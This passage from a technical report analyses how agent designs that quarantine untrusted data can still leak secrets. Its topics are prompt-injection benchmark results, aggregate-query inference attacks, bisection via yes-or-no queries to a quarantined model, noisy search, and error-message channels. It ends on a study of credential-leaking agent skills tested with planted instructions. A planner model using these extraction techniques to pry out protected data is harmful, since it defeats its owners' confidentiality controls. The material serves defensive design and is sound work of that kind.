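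Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 user tasks and 36 planted attacks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack environments. With GPT-4o and no policy checks, 152 attacks succeeded against a basic planner and 21 against FIDES. With the checks on, Costa and colleagues found that none succeeded against either. AgentDojo's scoring still counted three against FIDES, which they dismissed after inspecting them by hand. The benchmark can count an attack as successful when the agent requests a forbidden tool, even if the policy then blocks the call.

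This result doesn't test the limits on types. Costa and colleagues left constrained decoding out of the evaluation because most of the benchmark's tasks didn't need it. The planner could specify an answer type, but nothing forced the quarantined model to follow it. Variables hid only untrusted data. The zero is evidence that policy checks on tool calls work against these attacks, but it doesn't measure how much a typed answer reveals to the planner.

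AgentDojo has also aged. Kravchenko and colleagues skipped it because, they say, frontier models now resist its attack templates without any defence.

Jacob and colleagues enforced their schemas with the structured-output feature that most model providers offer. They built two versions of each of three agents, an ordinary one and one with typed answers.

| Agent | Model | Tasks completed, ordinary | Tasks completed, typed answers | Attacks succeeding, ordinary | Attacks succeeding, typed answers |
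|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online shopping | GPT-4o | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Calendar scheduling | GPT-4o | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Bug fixing | GPT-5.2 | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0% |

The zeros are less informative than they look, since each agent faced a single attack text and the design rules out that kind of attack anyway. The completion rates are more useful, and they did not fall for shopping and scheduling, because a few scores or time slots contain what the agent needs. Bug fixing dropped by 23 percentage points, which Jacob and colleagues attribute to the importance of the natural-language description in real bug reports. For the institute, this suggests that typed answers will have little effect on task completion for feasibility and delays but will reduce it substantially for anything like the note on how to obtain approvals.

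None of the three studies measured what the planner could learn about the hidden text. The scheduling attack involved confidential data, but the test was whether the agent would email its user's calendar to an outsider. Jacob and colleagues note that a hostile document can still mislead the planner by causing the quarantined agent to return a false but valid value. Kravchenko and colleagues give the same warning about their checker.

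Kravchenko and colleagues ran APPA with three models on two benchmarks, one of agent security threats and one of office workflows, which they call Bench-Corp. No attack succeeded in 1,320 episodes, and the agents completed between 64% and 91% of tasks, depending on the model and benchmark. Without child branches, one model's completion rate on Bench-Corp fell from 88% to 56.5%, and still no attacks succeeded. Child branches, which read in isolation and return results through a narrow channel, therefore contributed a good deal to task completion.

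Kravchenko and colleagues also tested two configurations of FIDES, and attacks on Bench-Corp succeeded against them in 26% to 35% of episodes. This is consistent with Costa and colleagues' zero, because Kravchenko and colleagues wrote their own FIDES policies, which didn't cover some of the benchmark's rules, such as who exactly may receive a document. These attacks, too, concerned harmful actions and leaks to outsiders, so no experiment has yet checked the calculated capacity of `attest-schema`.

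### Tool results without a schema

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Channels, Not Just Storage*, measured something closer to leakage, though without typed answers. They built a small tool workflow around five sensitive items. Each query made the system retrieve two of them, and one version of the workflow echoed the tool's result to the user. The attacker, an outside user, could send 30 queries, with wording such as "verbatim" or "raw json" to draw the items out. They ran this five times on each of five models.

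The "any extracted rate" is the share of queries that revealed at least one item, and the "complete extraction rate" is the share that revealed everything the system had retrieved for that query. Neither measures the share of the secret data that leaked, which depends on the number of different items recovered over all 30 queries.

| Model | Queries revealing at least one item | Queries revealing everything retrieved | Different items recovered, out of 5 | Queries revealing at least one item, without extraction wording |
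|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 36.7% | 36.0% | 5.0 | 6.7% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 37.3% | 36.7% | 5.0 | 0.7% |
| Qwen3.5-plus | 40.0% | 40.0% | 4.6 | 0% |
| DeepSeek | 100% | 99.3% | 5.0 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 5.0 | 2.0% |

The MiniMax models leaked all five items over 30 queries, even though their leak rate per query was much lower than GPT-4o's. Another metric, "extraction efficiency", divides the number of distinct items recovered by the total number of retrievals. With five items and 60 retrievals, the maximum is 8.3%, so a score of 8.3% means that every item leaked.

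The last column shows that the models seldom revealed the items when nobody pushed for them. That is reassuring about ordinary use, but a different prompt could get a different reaction, whereas a limit on the possible answers holds for any wording. One of Huang and colleagues' variations supports this. When they changed the retrieval rule so that the system only ever selected two of the five items, every model leaked exactly two.

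A manual review of 200 outputs from across the experiments also found 12 in which the automatic check had missed paraphrased sensitive content. A designer who instead counts the possible answers doesn't have to recognise paraphrases.

The study has clear limits for the institute's purposes. The workflow was artificial, the store held only five items, and the models already had the secrets in their context, which the institute's planner never should. The study does show what to expect from a model that holds the data when nothing outside the model restricts what it outputs. A quarantined model without a schema is in much the same position.

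### Guessing hidden fields from visible ones

A schema limits what a new answer adds, but the planner also reasons from the fields it is allowed to see. Costa and colleagues found this by accident in one of AgentDojo's banking tasks, where the user asks the agent to change the account password if there is a suspicious transaction. FIDES treated the amounts and dates of recent transactions as trusted and showed them to the planner, but hid the untrusted subject lines in variables. The planner saw one large amount, judged the transaction suspicious and changed the password without inspecting any subject lines or violating any policy.

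A simpler version of the planner, which could not inspect variables, made similar guesses. Asked for the price of a New Year's gift, it found the only transaction dated January 1 and reported the amount. Asked to recommend a highly rated hotel, it picked the right one from the names, without any ratings or reviews. With GPT-4o, this planner completed 43% of the travel tasks, although Costa and colleagues classified every task in that set as requiring a language model to read hidden content. Guessing explains only part of that figure, because AgentDojo's scoring was lenient in places and some tasks were complete even if the agent did nothing.

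Costa and colleagues treat these guesses as unreliable successes. For the institute they are leaks, because the planner reached a correct conclusion about hidden text from fields that the policy had released. The label on the subject line was accurate and the application enforced it, but no label recorded that the amount and the date were related to the subject.

The institute's nine-bit answer has the same weakness. Delay and category together have 256 combinations, so if the 1,024 suppliers were spread evenly over them, an honest answer would leave four candidates. In practice the spread will be uneven, and an unusual delay may identify a single firm. Reporting the delay in steps of eight days would shorten the answer by 3 bits and make each answer match more firms, but the planner could then schedule an experiment only to within about a week.

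The institute can estimate this leak before it deploys anything. It could give a model the permitted fields from past orders, ask it to name the supplier, and compare its success rate with and without the fields. If the model is right once in 1,024 tries without the fields and once in eight with them, the fields leak 7 bits by the min-entropy measure. This test can show that a schema reveals too much, but passing it doesn't prove the schema is safe, because a better guesser might succeed more often.

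## Counts, averages and other aggregates

A schema limits how much information an answer about one record can carry, but often the planner doesn't need to know about any particular record. To schedule an experiment, it might ask how many of last year's orders arrived late, or what ten suppliers charge on average for a solvent. A tool can compute the answer from the hidden records and return a single number. However, Denning and Schlorer point out in *Inference Controls for Statistical Databases* that statistics contain small traces of the underlying data, and that someone who correlates enough statistics can infer an individual's data.

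Some aggregates reveal a record immediately. The highest of ten prices is one supplier's price, and so is the median of eleven. If the planner asks how many of ten orders needed a second signature and the answer is ten, it learns that each of them did.

An average of ten secret prices is secret under the join rule, so showing it to the planner is a declassification, and someone has to decide whether it is safe. The label isn't enough to decide this, because it records where the average came from but not which other numbers the planner already has. *Secure Databases* (1979) raised this objection to the flow-tracking systems of its day, which had "no notion of a history of information already given out". Denning and Denning's *Data Security* treats inference controls, which stop people from combining statistics to deduce confidential facts, as a separate safeguard from flow controls.

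### Subtracting one average from another

Suppose the institute hides each supplier's price but lets the planner ask for averages. The average over ten suppliers is $4,200. The planner asks again, leaving out Acme, and gets $4,150. Acme's price is then

10 × 4,200 − 9 × 4,150 = 42,000 − 37,350 = $4,650.

This is called differencing. Rounding the averages makes it less precise, because the multiplication magnifies the rounding error. If the tool rounds both averages to the nearest dollar, the planner can calculate Acme's price to within $9.50. Rounding them to the nearest $100 widens the margin to $950, but also makes the averages less useful for planning.

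The planner can also do this without choosing its groups. If it queries the average price of all orders once on Monday and once on Tuesday, and one order arrives in between, it can calculate the new order's price from the two averages and the number of orders.

### Why a minimum group size fails

An obvious defence is to refuse questions about groups smaller than some minimum, *k*. The tool must also refuse groups larger than *n* − *k*, where *n* is the number of records, because the planner could otherwise learn about a small group by subtracting the result for everyone else from the total. *The Tracker* (Denning, Denning and Schwartz, 1979) showed that this defence almost never works.

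One example is a college database of 12 employees that answers only questions about groups of 2 to 10 people. Someone who knows that Dodd is the only female computer science professor wants to find out her salary. The database does not report on a group of one, but it does give the total salary of all five women, $90,000, and of the four who are not computer science professors, $75,000. The difference, $15,000, is Dodd's salary.

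This attack needs a new pair of groups for each target. Denning and colleagues also found a "general tracker", a single group that exposes everyone. Any group with between 2*k* and *n* − 2*k* members will do, which here means 4 to 8, so the seven men qualify. The men earn $104,000 in total and the women $90,000, which makes $194,000 for the whole college. The questioner then asks for the total over everyone who is a man or a female computer science professor, which is $119,000, and over everyone who is a woman or a female computer science professor, which is $90,000. Together these two totals count Dodd twice and everyone else once, so her salary is 119,000 + 90,000 − 194,000 = $15,000. In general, if *q* is a total, *C* is the forbidden group and *T* is the tracker,

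*q*(*C*) = *q*(*C* or *T*) + *q*(*C* or not *T*) − *q*(everyone).

With 1,000 orders and a minimum group of 100, any group of 200 to 800 orders is a general tracker, such as the orders placed before July if there are that many. Raising the minimum above a quarter of the records rules out general trackers, but a similar method with two overlapping groups can work until the minimum reaches a third. At that point the tool would refuse every question about fewer than 333 orders. Denning and colleagues conclude that severe size limits can ruin a database as a source of statistics without securing it. Trackers are also easy to find, and Denning and colleagues cite a calculation by Schlorer that often more than 99% of the possible groups are trackers, if the values in each category are equally likely.

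One defence they mention is to divide the records into fixed blocks and answer queries only about whole blocks. The institute could report only quarterly totals. Subtracting one total from another could then isolate nothing smaller than a quarter's orders, provided that the tool releases each total only after the quarter has ended, so that no new order changes it. The planner could no longer ask about one material or one laboratory.

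### How many accurate answers give away the whole dataset

Adding small errors to the answers would defeat exact subtraction. Dinur and Nissim (2003), in *Revealing Information While Preserving Privacy*, worked out how large the errors must be. In their model, each of *n* records holds one secret bit. A question can cover any subset of the records, and the answer is the number of ones in that subset, with an error of at most *E*.

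Suppose the bit records whether an order needed a second signature, there are 1,000 orders, and every answer is within 10 of the true count. A planner that has asked about every possible subset looks for any list of 1,000 bits that agrees with all the answers to within 10. The true list qualifies, so the search will succeed. Let *m* be the number of orders where the list it finds has a zero and the true list has a one. For the subset containing just those orders, the true count is *m* and the found list's count is 0. The tool's answer was within 10 of both, so *m* is at most 20. The same limit applies to orders where the found list has a one and the true list has a zero. The found list is therefore wrong about at most 40 orders, or 4*E* for a maximum error of *E*, and right about at least 96%.

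Dinur and Nissim's main result needs far fewer than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ questions, a number nobody could ask. If the errors are well below √*n* (about 32 for 1,000 orders), an efficient algorithm can recover nearly all the bits from about *n*(log *n*)² questions about random subsets. That is roughly 100,000 questions for 1,000 orders, and later attacks reduced the number to about *n*. The threshold is √*n* because two lists that disagree on a sizeable share of their bits usually differ by about that much when summed over a random subset, so smaller errors can't hide the difference over many questions.

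The bit counts used for schemas give the minimum number of answers any such attack needs. An exact count over 1,000 orders has at most 1,001 possible values and carries just under 10 bits, so recovering 1,000 independent bits takes at least 101 answers. A tool that answers only 20 such questions over its lifetime can't reveal the whole column, although it may still reveal the few records the planner targets.

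The attack also requires the questioner to know which records each answer covers. *Anonymization*, a review of privacy attacks, describes extensions to more natural statistics that meet this requirement by assuming the attacker knows everything about each person except one sensitive attribute. The review calls this an important limitation in practice. It limits the attack less at the institute, where the planner may have placed the orders itself and know their numbers, dates and materials. A tool that lets such a planner filter by these fields and accurately answers unlimited questions will in effect give it the hidden column. *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* quotes a textbook's summary of the principle: "overly accurate answers to too many questions will inevitably destroy privacy."

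### The 2010 census

The US Census Bureau published more than 150 billion statistics from its 2010 count of 308.7 million people, many of them for single census blocks, the smallest areas it uses. Before tabulating, it swapped some households' records with those of households elsewhere, but otherwise it relied on aggregation to protect the tables. Abowd, Adams and colleagues (2023), in *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census*, tested whether this was enough.

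The reconstruction of individual records used 34 of the 180 published sets of tables. Every count in a table is a sum over unknown records, so the tables form a large system of equations with whole-number solutions. For each block, standard optimisation software found a list of records that fitted the tables. In one block in Jefferson County, Alabama, only one list of 16 people fits. It contains a single man aged 67 to 69, so anyone who knows his address and age can look up the race and ethnicity on his record.

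Abowd and colleagues then calculated how far two lists that fit the same tables could differ. For 70% of inhabited blocks, home to 97 million people, the lists could not differ at all, and an outsider could confirm this from the published tables alone. Without two of the 34 sets of tables, both about race, the figure was 82.9 million people, so adding those two sets determined the records of another 14.3 million.

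Critics had attacked an earlier version of this work, in which 46.48% of the reconstructed records matched a real person on block, age, sex, race and ethnicity. Ruggles and Van Riper (2021), in *The Role of Chance in the Census Bureau Database Reconstruction Experiment*, estimated that guessing would do nearly as well. In their simulation, a randomly chosen age and sex matched someone on the block 52.6% of the time. Assigning everyone the block's most common race and ethnicity is correct 77.8% of the time, so guesses would match on all these traits about 40.9% of the time. Muralidhar (2022), in *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack*, argued that a practically infinite number of reconstructions fit the tables, each assigning people different identities.

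The uniqueness calculation rebuts Muralidhar's objection for the 97 million people whose blocks allow only one list, but not for the other two-thirds of the population. It also weakens the argument that the matches were due to chance, since a list that is the only one to fit the tables isn't a lucky guess. Ruggles and Van Riper's own figures also weaken that argument for blocks of fewer than ten people, where guessing got age and sex right 2.6% of the time, while the Bureau matched all four characteristics just over 20% of the time. However, the 2023 result is exact only for age groups, some five years wide, and it recovers the swapped records, which are not always the true ones.

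It is harder to tell whether the reconstruction harms anyone. *A Note on the Misinterpretation of the US Census Re-identification Attack* argues that the census is meant to allow people to guess a block's majority race. Abowd and colleagues therefore looked at people whose race and ethnicity differ from the most common combination on their block, for whom that guess is always wrong. They report that an attacker could infer the race and ethnicity of 3.4 million such people in the fully reconstructed blocks with 95% accuracy. The attacker would already need their names, addresses, sexes and ages. *It's None of Their Damn Business*, a history of census confidentiality, says there is no documented case of an outsider revealing an identified person's responses from the decennial census. This matters less for the institute, because its planner may already know which orders the records describe.

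### Differential privacy

Differential privacy, which grew out of reconstruction attacks, limits how much any one record can affect an answer. A randomised procedure *M* is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets *D* and *D*′ that differ only in that one contains a record the other lacks, and for any set *S* of possible outputs,

Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ *e*^ε × Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*].

A smaller ε means that the two cases are harder to tell apart.

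One record changes a count by at most 1. To protect a count, the tool can add random noise from the Laplace distribution, whose density at *z* is (ε/2)*e*^(−ε|*z*|). Suppose 42 orders arrived late and the institute sets ε to 0.5. The noise then averages 2 in size and stays within 6 about 95% of the time. The tool might return 44 to the planner. That answer is only *e*^0.5, or 1.65, times as likely with a true count of 42 as with 41. If the planner already had the records of all the other orders and put the chance of one more late order at 50%, no answer could justify more than 62% confidence about whether that order existed.

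This holds for one release. The losses add up when the tool answers more questions. If it drew fresh noise each time the planner repeated a question, the planner could average the noise away.

Averages need more noise than counts, because one record can change a total by a large amount. If prices run up to $10,000, a total with ε at 0.5 needs noise with an average size of $20,000. This makes the average price wrong by about $2,000 for ten orders, which is too inaccurate for comparing suppliers, but by only about $20 for 1,000 orders. Differential privacy therefore suits questions about large groups and works poorly for the institute's question about ten suppliers.

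The Census Bureau adopted differential privacy for the 2020 census but has since had to stop adding noise. The US Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026) bans noise in any new statistical product from the Bureau. The department prefers coarsening (rounding, ranges and larger groups) and allows withholding figures as a last resort. The Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) mentions concerns that noise made the statistics less accurate and less trustworthy. Abowd, formerly the Bureau's chief scientist, says in Montana Public Radio's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (2026) that coarsening is "guaranteed to reduce the level of detail drastically". The institute must also choose between noise and coarsening. Coarse figures are easier for a planner to use correctly, but coarsening gives no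 general guarantee that combining them won't reveal protected information.

### Facts that no single record holds

The guarantee covers one record, but the institute's secrets often span many. If one supplier filled 200 of the orders, removing that supplier changes 200 records, and the factor rises from 1.65 to 1.65^200, which gives no practical protection. To hide whether the institute uses that supplier, the tool would have to treat all of a supplier's orders as one record. With up to 200 orders per supplier, the noise on a count would average 400 instead of 2.

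Differential privacy protects individual records, not facts about the dataset as a whole. Abowd and colleagues describe the aim as "leave-one-out" reasoning, which means preventing only those inferences about a person that would have been impossible without that person's record. The institute's approval limit could still be inferred if any one order were removed. Suppose the planner asks how many orders were approved with a single signature in each $1,000 price band. The bands below $5,000 each contain about 100 such orders, and those above contain none. Noise that rarely exceeds 6 doesn't obscure the drop, so the planner learns that the limit is about $5,000, even though the privacy guarantee holds for every order.

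More noise would hide the limit only if it made a band of 100 orders look like an empty one, and the counts would then be useless for planning. The institute would do better not to let the planner query by price band. It could still release a noisy count of late deliveries by month, as long as lateness is unrelated to who approved the order.

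## Repeated yes-or-no questions

Even if the planner can't get counts by price band, it may be able to ask a quarantined model about the approval limit directly. In FIDES, it can send a plain-language question to `query_llm`, request a Boolean and `inspect` the reply. If the institute's policy lets the planner read true-or-false answers about confidential records, restricting each answer to a Boolean doesn't stop it from asking again.

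### Halving the possibilities

Suppose the limit is $5,000. The planner first asks whether the limit is at least $32,768. The answer is "no", which leaves the 32,768 values from $0 to $32,767. It then asks whether the limit is at least $16,384, and keeps halving the remaining range with each question. After eight answers it knows the limit is between $4,864 and $5,119, and after sixteen it knows the exact figure. With 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", the answers are 0001001110001000, which is 5,000 in binary.

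This method is called bisection, or binary search. It can also identify the supplier, because the firms can be listed in any order. The planner can sort the 1,024 firms alphabetically, ask whether the supplier is among the first 512, and keep halving the remaining list until it has identified the supplier, which takes ten answers.

Bisection is adaptive, meaning that the planner picks each question after reading the previous answer. If the planner had complete freedom over the wording, it could learn just as much by asking in one batch whether each of the limit's sixteen binary digits is a 1.

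Adaptivity matters when the form of the questions is restricted, for example when the planner may ask only whether the limit is at least some amount. Sixteen questions still find the exact limit if each can depend on the earlier answers, but sixteen amounts chosen in advance only narrow it to one of 17 intervals, each about $3,855 wide. A fixed list would need all 65,535 amounts to guarantee finding the exact limit.

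Boreale and Pampaloni (2015), in *Quantitative information flow under generic leakage functions and adaptive adversaries*, prove that the gap can't be larger than this, because if the answers are deterministic, a fixed list of every question an adaptive strategy might ask reveals at least as much as the strategy does. They illustrate the gap with *N* envelopes, one of which holds a secret bit and the others hold that envelope's number. An adaptive player needs to open at most two, but a player who must choose the envelopes beforehand may have to open *N* − 1.

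### Reading text through true and false

The same method can recover text, but it takes more questions. Seven answers are enough to identify one of 95 printable characters, so 1,400 would recover a 200-character note one character at a time. The planner could use fewer questions because English is predictable and a language model can guess the next word, then ask whether the guess is right. A common rough estimate for English is about one bit per character, and at that rate the note would take about 200 well-chosen questions.

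The planner rarely needs the exact wording, though. If the only sensitive fact in the note is that one signature is enough for any order, a single yes-or-no question about that fact can reveal it.

Attackers have long used yes-or-no questions to read databases. A badly written website may let visitors insert their own text into its queries in SQL, the language programs use to query databases. The site may hide the results and show only generic error messages. *Blind SQL Injection*, from the software security foundation OWASP, describes how an attacker can still ask the database true-or-false questions and work out the answers from how the application responds. MITRE, a US non-profit that catalogues attack patterns, describes attackers mapping a database's structure with such questions, by hand or with an automated tool.

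In one respect, the institute is worse off than the target of a blind SQL injection, because that attacker needs a programming error to ask questions, whereas `query_llm` is meant to accept them. Programmers usually prevent SQL injection by fixing the wording of the query and accepting only values from the visitor, which is also one of the remedies available to the institute.

### When some answers are wrong

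A quarantined model will sometimes answer incorrectly. If each answer is wrong with probability *p*, independently of the others, it carries at most

*I*(*p*) = 1 + *p* log₂ *p* + (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

bits. *Noisy Sorting Capacity* (2022) explains the connection by treating the hidden value as a message and each question as one use of a noisy line. Dividing the size of the secret by *I*(*p*) gives the smallest average number of questions that can make the planner all but certain of the value.

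| Share of wrong answers | Bits per answer | Fewest questions for the supplier | Fewest questions for the approval limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 10 | 16 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.92 | 11 | 18 |
| 1 in 10 | 0.53 | 19 | 31 |
| 1 in 4 | 0.19 | 53 | 85 |
| 2 in 5 | 0.03 | 345 | 551 |

The answers become worthless only when half of them are wrong. In *Bits Leaked per Query*, Kaneko and Baldwin (2025) derive a similar bound for people who probe language models, in which the number of questions needed is inversely proportional to the information in each reply.

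Plain bisection is unreliable when answers can be wrong, because a single wrong answer permanently sends the search into the wrong half. If one answer in ten is wrong, the chance that all sixteen are right is only 19%. The planner could ask each question five times and use the majority answer, but that requires 80 questions and still finds the limit only 87% of the time.

A better method keeps a probability for every possible limit. After a "no" to $32,768, the upper half of the range keeps a probability of 10% instead of dropping out. The planner then asks about the amount that splits the total probability evenly, now about $18,204, and updates the probabilities again. If an early answer was wrong, later answers gradually move the search back to the right region. Gu and Xu (2023), in *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting*, quote a guarantee for a method of this kind that Burnashev and Zigangirov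 published in 1974. With one answer in ten wrong, the method needs at most 49 questions on average to find the institute's limit with 99% confidence.

Gu and Xu's method, which is optimal for very long searches, needs only about 2.6 more questions at this error rate to make a wrong result ten times less likely.

The model may also make more errors when the true answer is "no" than when it is "yes". Suppose it answers correctly nine times in ten when the truth is "yes", but at random when the truth is "no". *Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities* (2023) extends the analysis to such errors. Each answer would still carry about 0.15 bits, so the planner would need at least 109 questions to find the limit. That might be enough protection if something else capped the number of questions, but with errors this frequent, the planner's legitimate questions would also get useless answers.

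### Errors that repeat

All these figures assume that asking again gives a fresh chance at the right answer. If the quarantined model always gives the same reply to the same question, the planner learns nothing new by repeating it. Gu and Xu mention research on a related problem, sorting a list when each pair of items can be compared only once. It is then generally impossible to get the whole order right, but if errors are rare enough, one method still puts every item close to its proper place. The approval limit is probably similar. If the wrong answers are scattered, the planner can ask about many amounts around $5,000 and find roughly where the replies change from mostly "yes" to mostly "no".

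A consistent misreading of the record is harder to overcome. If the quarantined model always reads the limit as $50,000, its answers all agree, and the planner concludes that the limit is $50,000. The true limit stays secret, but the planner will attempt orders that can't go through.

The institute could use the same effect deliberately. It could shift the limit once by a random whole number of dollars, up to $500 either way, store the altered limit, and answer every question from it. However many questions the planner asks, it can learn only the altered limit, which leaves about 1,001 possible true limits, so about 6 of the 16 bits leak. But some orders within $500 of the true limit will always get the wrong feasibility answer. If the institute used a new shift for every answer, the planner could average the shifts out by repeating a question, as it could with fresh noise on a repeated count.

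*Fresh Keys, Stale Secrets* (2026) proves a similar result for firms that disguise their figures before putting them in prompts. If a firm reuses the same secret disguise, a series of prompts reveals no more than a single exact view of all the disguised figures would. This limit does not hold if the firm uses a new disguise for each prompt, and some methods of disguise then eventually reveal the true values. The theorem covers only the numbers, not the text around them.

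### What the argument for Booleans leaves open

Costa et al. and Jacob et al. accept Boolean answers because an attacker who controls the record can do little with one bit. The attacker can turn a "no" into a "yes", but the planner wrote the question and was prepared for either answer. Jacob et al. therefore do not restrict the flow from the planner to the quarantined agent.

The institute has to restrict that direction because a planner that writes the question chooses which bit it receives. Costa and colleagues also say that low-capacity outputs are less useful for exfiltrating information, which is true of a single answer but not of a long series.

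Over a system's lifetime, the planner's freedom to choose its questions matters more than the number of possible answers to each one. If a policy allows only one fixed question about each order, with 512 possible answers, the planner can ask it a thousand times about the same order and never learn more than nine bits, as long as the record and the answer don't change. If a policy instead returns only true or false but lets the planner ask anything, the planner can exceed nine bits at the tenth question and learn both the supplier and the approval limit after 26.

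### Fixing the list of questions

If the designers write all the questions in advance, they can calculate the most that the list can leak. Boreale and Pampaloni call two secrets indistinguishable if no available question separates them. No sequence of questions can separate them, so the planner can learn at most which group of indistinguishable secrets contains the true one. This maximum is the same whether or not the planner chooses each question based on earlier answers.

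In one example, an attacker is looking for one patient's record among ten hospital records and can ask for the patient's postcode, age and discharge date. A sample strategy with two adaptive questions yields 2.45 bits of information, and asking all three yields 2.92. Identifying the record for certain would take 3.32 bits, but two pairs of records match on all three fields, so further questions don't help.

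The institute's list might contain four questions about an order: whether it is feasible, and whether it will arrive within two, four or eight weeks. Only eight combinations of answers are possible, because an order that arrives within two weeks also arrives within four and eight. The answers can therefore reveal at most 3 bits about an order, however often the planner uses the list.

A planner that can choose *X* in the question "Is an order for $*X* feasible?" can find the order limit by bisection, even though each answer is only yes or no. If the application accepts only multiples of $5,000, the answers divide the possible limits into 14 groups and reveal at most 3.8 bits, but the planner can no longer ask whether a $7,000 order is feasible. An ordering tool that refuses orders above the limit can reveal the same information, so it needs the same restriction.

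Reviewing the planner's own questions one by one is not a dependable alternative to a fixed list. Boreale and Pampaloni prove that, for a system described by a logical formula, even deciding whether any single question reveals something about a one-bit secret is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known.

### Writing the questions before seeing an answer

*SPA* prevents the planner from adapting its questions. The planner runs once per user request and writes a complete plan, including any prompts for the quarantined model, before any tool runs. It receives no results and isn't notified if the checker rejects the plan.

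The limit stays secret here because the application withholds the answers. If it delivered them all at the end, sixteen questions about binary digits would still reveal the limit. Writing the questions in advance would then protect the limit only if the designers also restricted the form of the questions, as with the sixteen amounts that narrow the limit to an interval of about $3,855. SPA's plans can also contain branches and loops, so a plan could probably carry out a bisection. The planner would not learn the result unless it could see which branches ran.

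A planner that works this way can't change course after a surprising answer. On the AgentDojo benchmark, SPA completed 53.0% of tasks without flow control and 29.0% with it. *SPA* attributes the drop mainly to integrity checks that reject plans passing untrusted tool outputs to sensitive actions, so these figures don't isolate the effect of planning in advance.

### Caching answers and capping their number

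A cache stores the first answer to each question and returns it whenever the planner repeats the question, which stops the planner from averaging out random errors. It does not prevent plain bisection, where every question is different. It is also easy to evade when the questions are in plain language, because "at least $5,000" and "no less than $5,000" are different strings. The application could recognise such repeats by requiring structured questions with a field, a comparison and a value. However, caching also prevents the planner from correcting an unintentional mistake by asking again, and it may return an outdated answer after the record changes.

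A cap on the number of answers limits the total information leaked, whatever the planner asks. Eight true-or-false answers can narrow the approval limit to 256 values or the supplier to four firms. The planner could still use one of the eight to learn the note's only sensitive fact.

*L3M* (2026) outlines a design, not yet implemented, that counts the information in each answer. The side without the secrets writes a menu of *N* options, and the side with the secrets picks one, which reveals at most log₂(*N*) bits. A yes-or-no question is a menu of two options. The limit assumes that the receiving side can understand the menu without information from the secret, and the design separately counts any option whose text derives from the secret. But the side that must not learn the secret still writes the menu, so it has the same freedom as the institute's planner, and only the running total of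 bits protects the secret.

Limits with similar bit totals can also give different guarantees. *Answer-Only Disclosure* (2026) gives each answer a budget in nats, a unit of about 1.44 bits. A budget of 4 nats, or 5.8 bits, allows up to a 34% chance of guessing a random six-digit code, because the ledger limits only the average leakage and a rare answer could reveal the whole code. A cap of six yes-or-no answers limits that chance to at most 64 in a million, because the planner could receive only 64 different sets of answers.

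Whether ordinary work fits under a cap depends on the tasks. In PlanTwin, a gatekeeper on the user's side enforces a disclosure budget for each object. Yu and colleagues report that 60 tasks used about 60% of the budget on average with each of four planners, and that no object exceeded its limit. They attribute the similarity across planners to the gatekeeper's disclosure policy, not to the planners' behaviour. But the budget is a sum of amounts assigned to fields, not a count of questions, so the institute can't use this result to estimate how many yes-or-no questions its own tasks would need.

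The institute must also decide what the cap applies to. *Answer-Only Disclosure* recommends one ledger per document, because budgets add up across answers about the same context. The approval limit, however, appears in every purchasing record. With a cap of eight questions per record, the planner could learn the exact limit by asking eight questions about one order and eight about the next. The cap on questions about the limit therefore has to cover all orders together, even if the planner then runs out of feasibility answers partway through a large batch.

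## Error messages, refusals and hints for recovery

A cap on the number of answers is easy to evade if it counts only successful ones. When the purchasing tool rejects an order, the planner still receives a response, which may depend on the approval limit. How much can leak depends on how the application reports the failure.

### One failed order, reported three ways

Suppose the limit is $5,000 and the planner tries to place an order for $7,000.

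| Form of the report | What the planner reads | Most it can carry | What the planner learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare failure | "failed" | 1 bit | the limit may be below $7,000 |
| One of 8 error codes | `LIMIT_EXCEEDED` | 3 bits | the limit is below $7,000 |
| Error text | "Total $7,000 exceeds limit $5,000 (supplier: Acme)" | no useful bound | the exact limit and the supplier |

Tallam and Miller (2025) describe the first case in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, a commentary on CaMeL, an agent design that also separates a planner from a quarantined model. They write that if a program fails only when a secret meets some condition, each execution leaks one bit. As with other yes-or-no answers, one bit is the most an execution can leak on average, and a rare failure can reveal more. But the planner can't be sure that the limit caused the failure, because the supplier might be out of stock or the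 network might be down.

An error code chosen from a list of eight can carry up to 3 bits, or about 3.17 if success counts as a ninth outcome. This limit holds only if the list is fixed, because a tool that can invent new codes can write anything in them.

There is no useful bound on how much error text can leak, because programmers write it for whoever has to fix the problem and tend to include the values that caused it. The message in the table reveals all 26 bits of the supplier and the limit. A stack trace, which lists the functions that were running when a program failed, can run to thousands of characters. However, a sentence that the programmer wrote in full beforehand, such as "The order exceeds the approval limit", leaks no more than an error code would, however long it is.

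These bounds all apply to a single use. A planner that can retry with a different amount gets a new outcome each time, so it can find the limit by bisection even if every failure returns the same message, "failed".

### How error text reaches the model

When a program can't continue, it raises an exception, which usually contains a message. The exception passes up through the functions that called the failing one until some part of the program handles it. In an agent, the application that runs the tools often handles it, and may append the message to the conversation so that the planner can correct its call. This helps if the planner has mistyped a date, but the message can also reveal protected data, such as a supplier's name. Labels on the fields of a successful result don't protect the message, because an exception doesn't have those fields. The application has to label the message itself,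 and the safe label is the join of the labels on everything the tool had read.

Tools also print text while they run. Programs have one standard stream for ordinary output (stdout) and another for errors (stderr). An agent framework that runs a tool as a script may capture both and pass them to the model.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, studied how agent skills expose passwords, API keys and other credentials. They drew a random sample of 17,022 skills from the 170,226 on the SkillsMP marketplace in February 2026. They searched these for credential-related keywords and analysed the surrounding code and instructions, which left 3,156 candidates. They ran each candidate in a sandbox with fake credentials, three times on ordinary tasks and three times with a hostile instruction planted in the content it processed. Three reviewers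 examined the 1,427 skills that behaved suspiciously.

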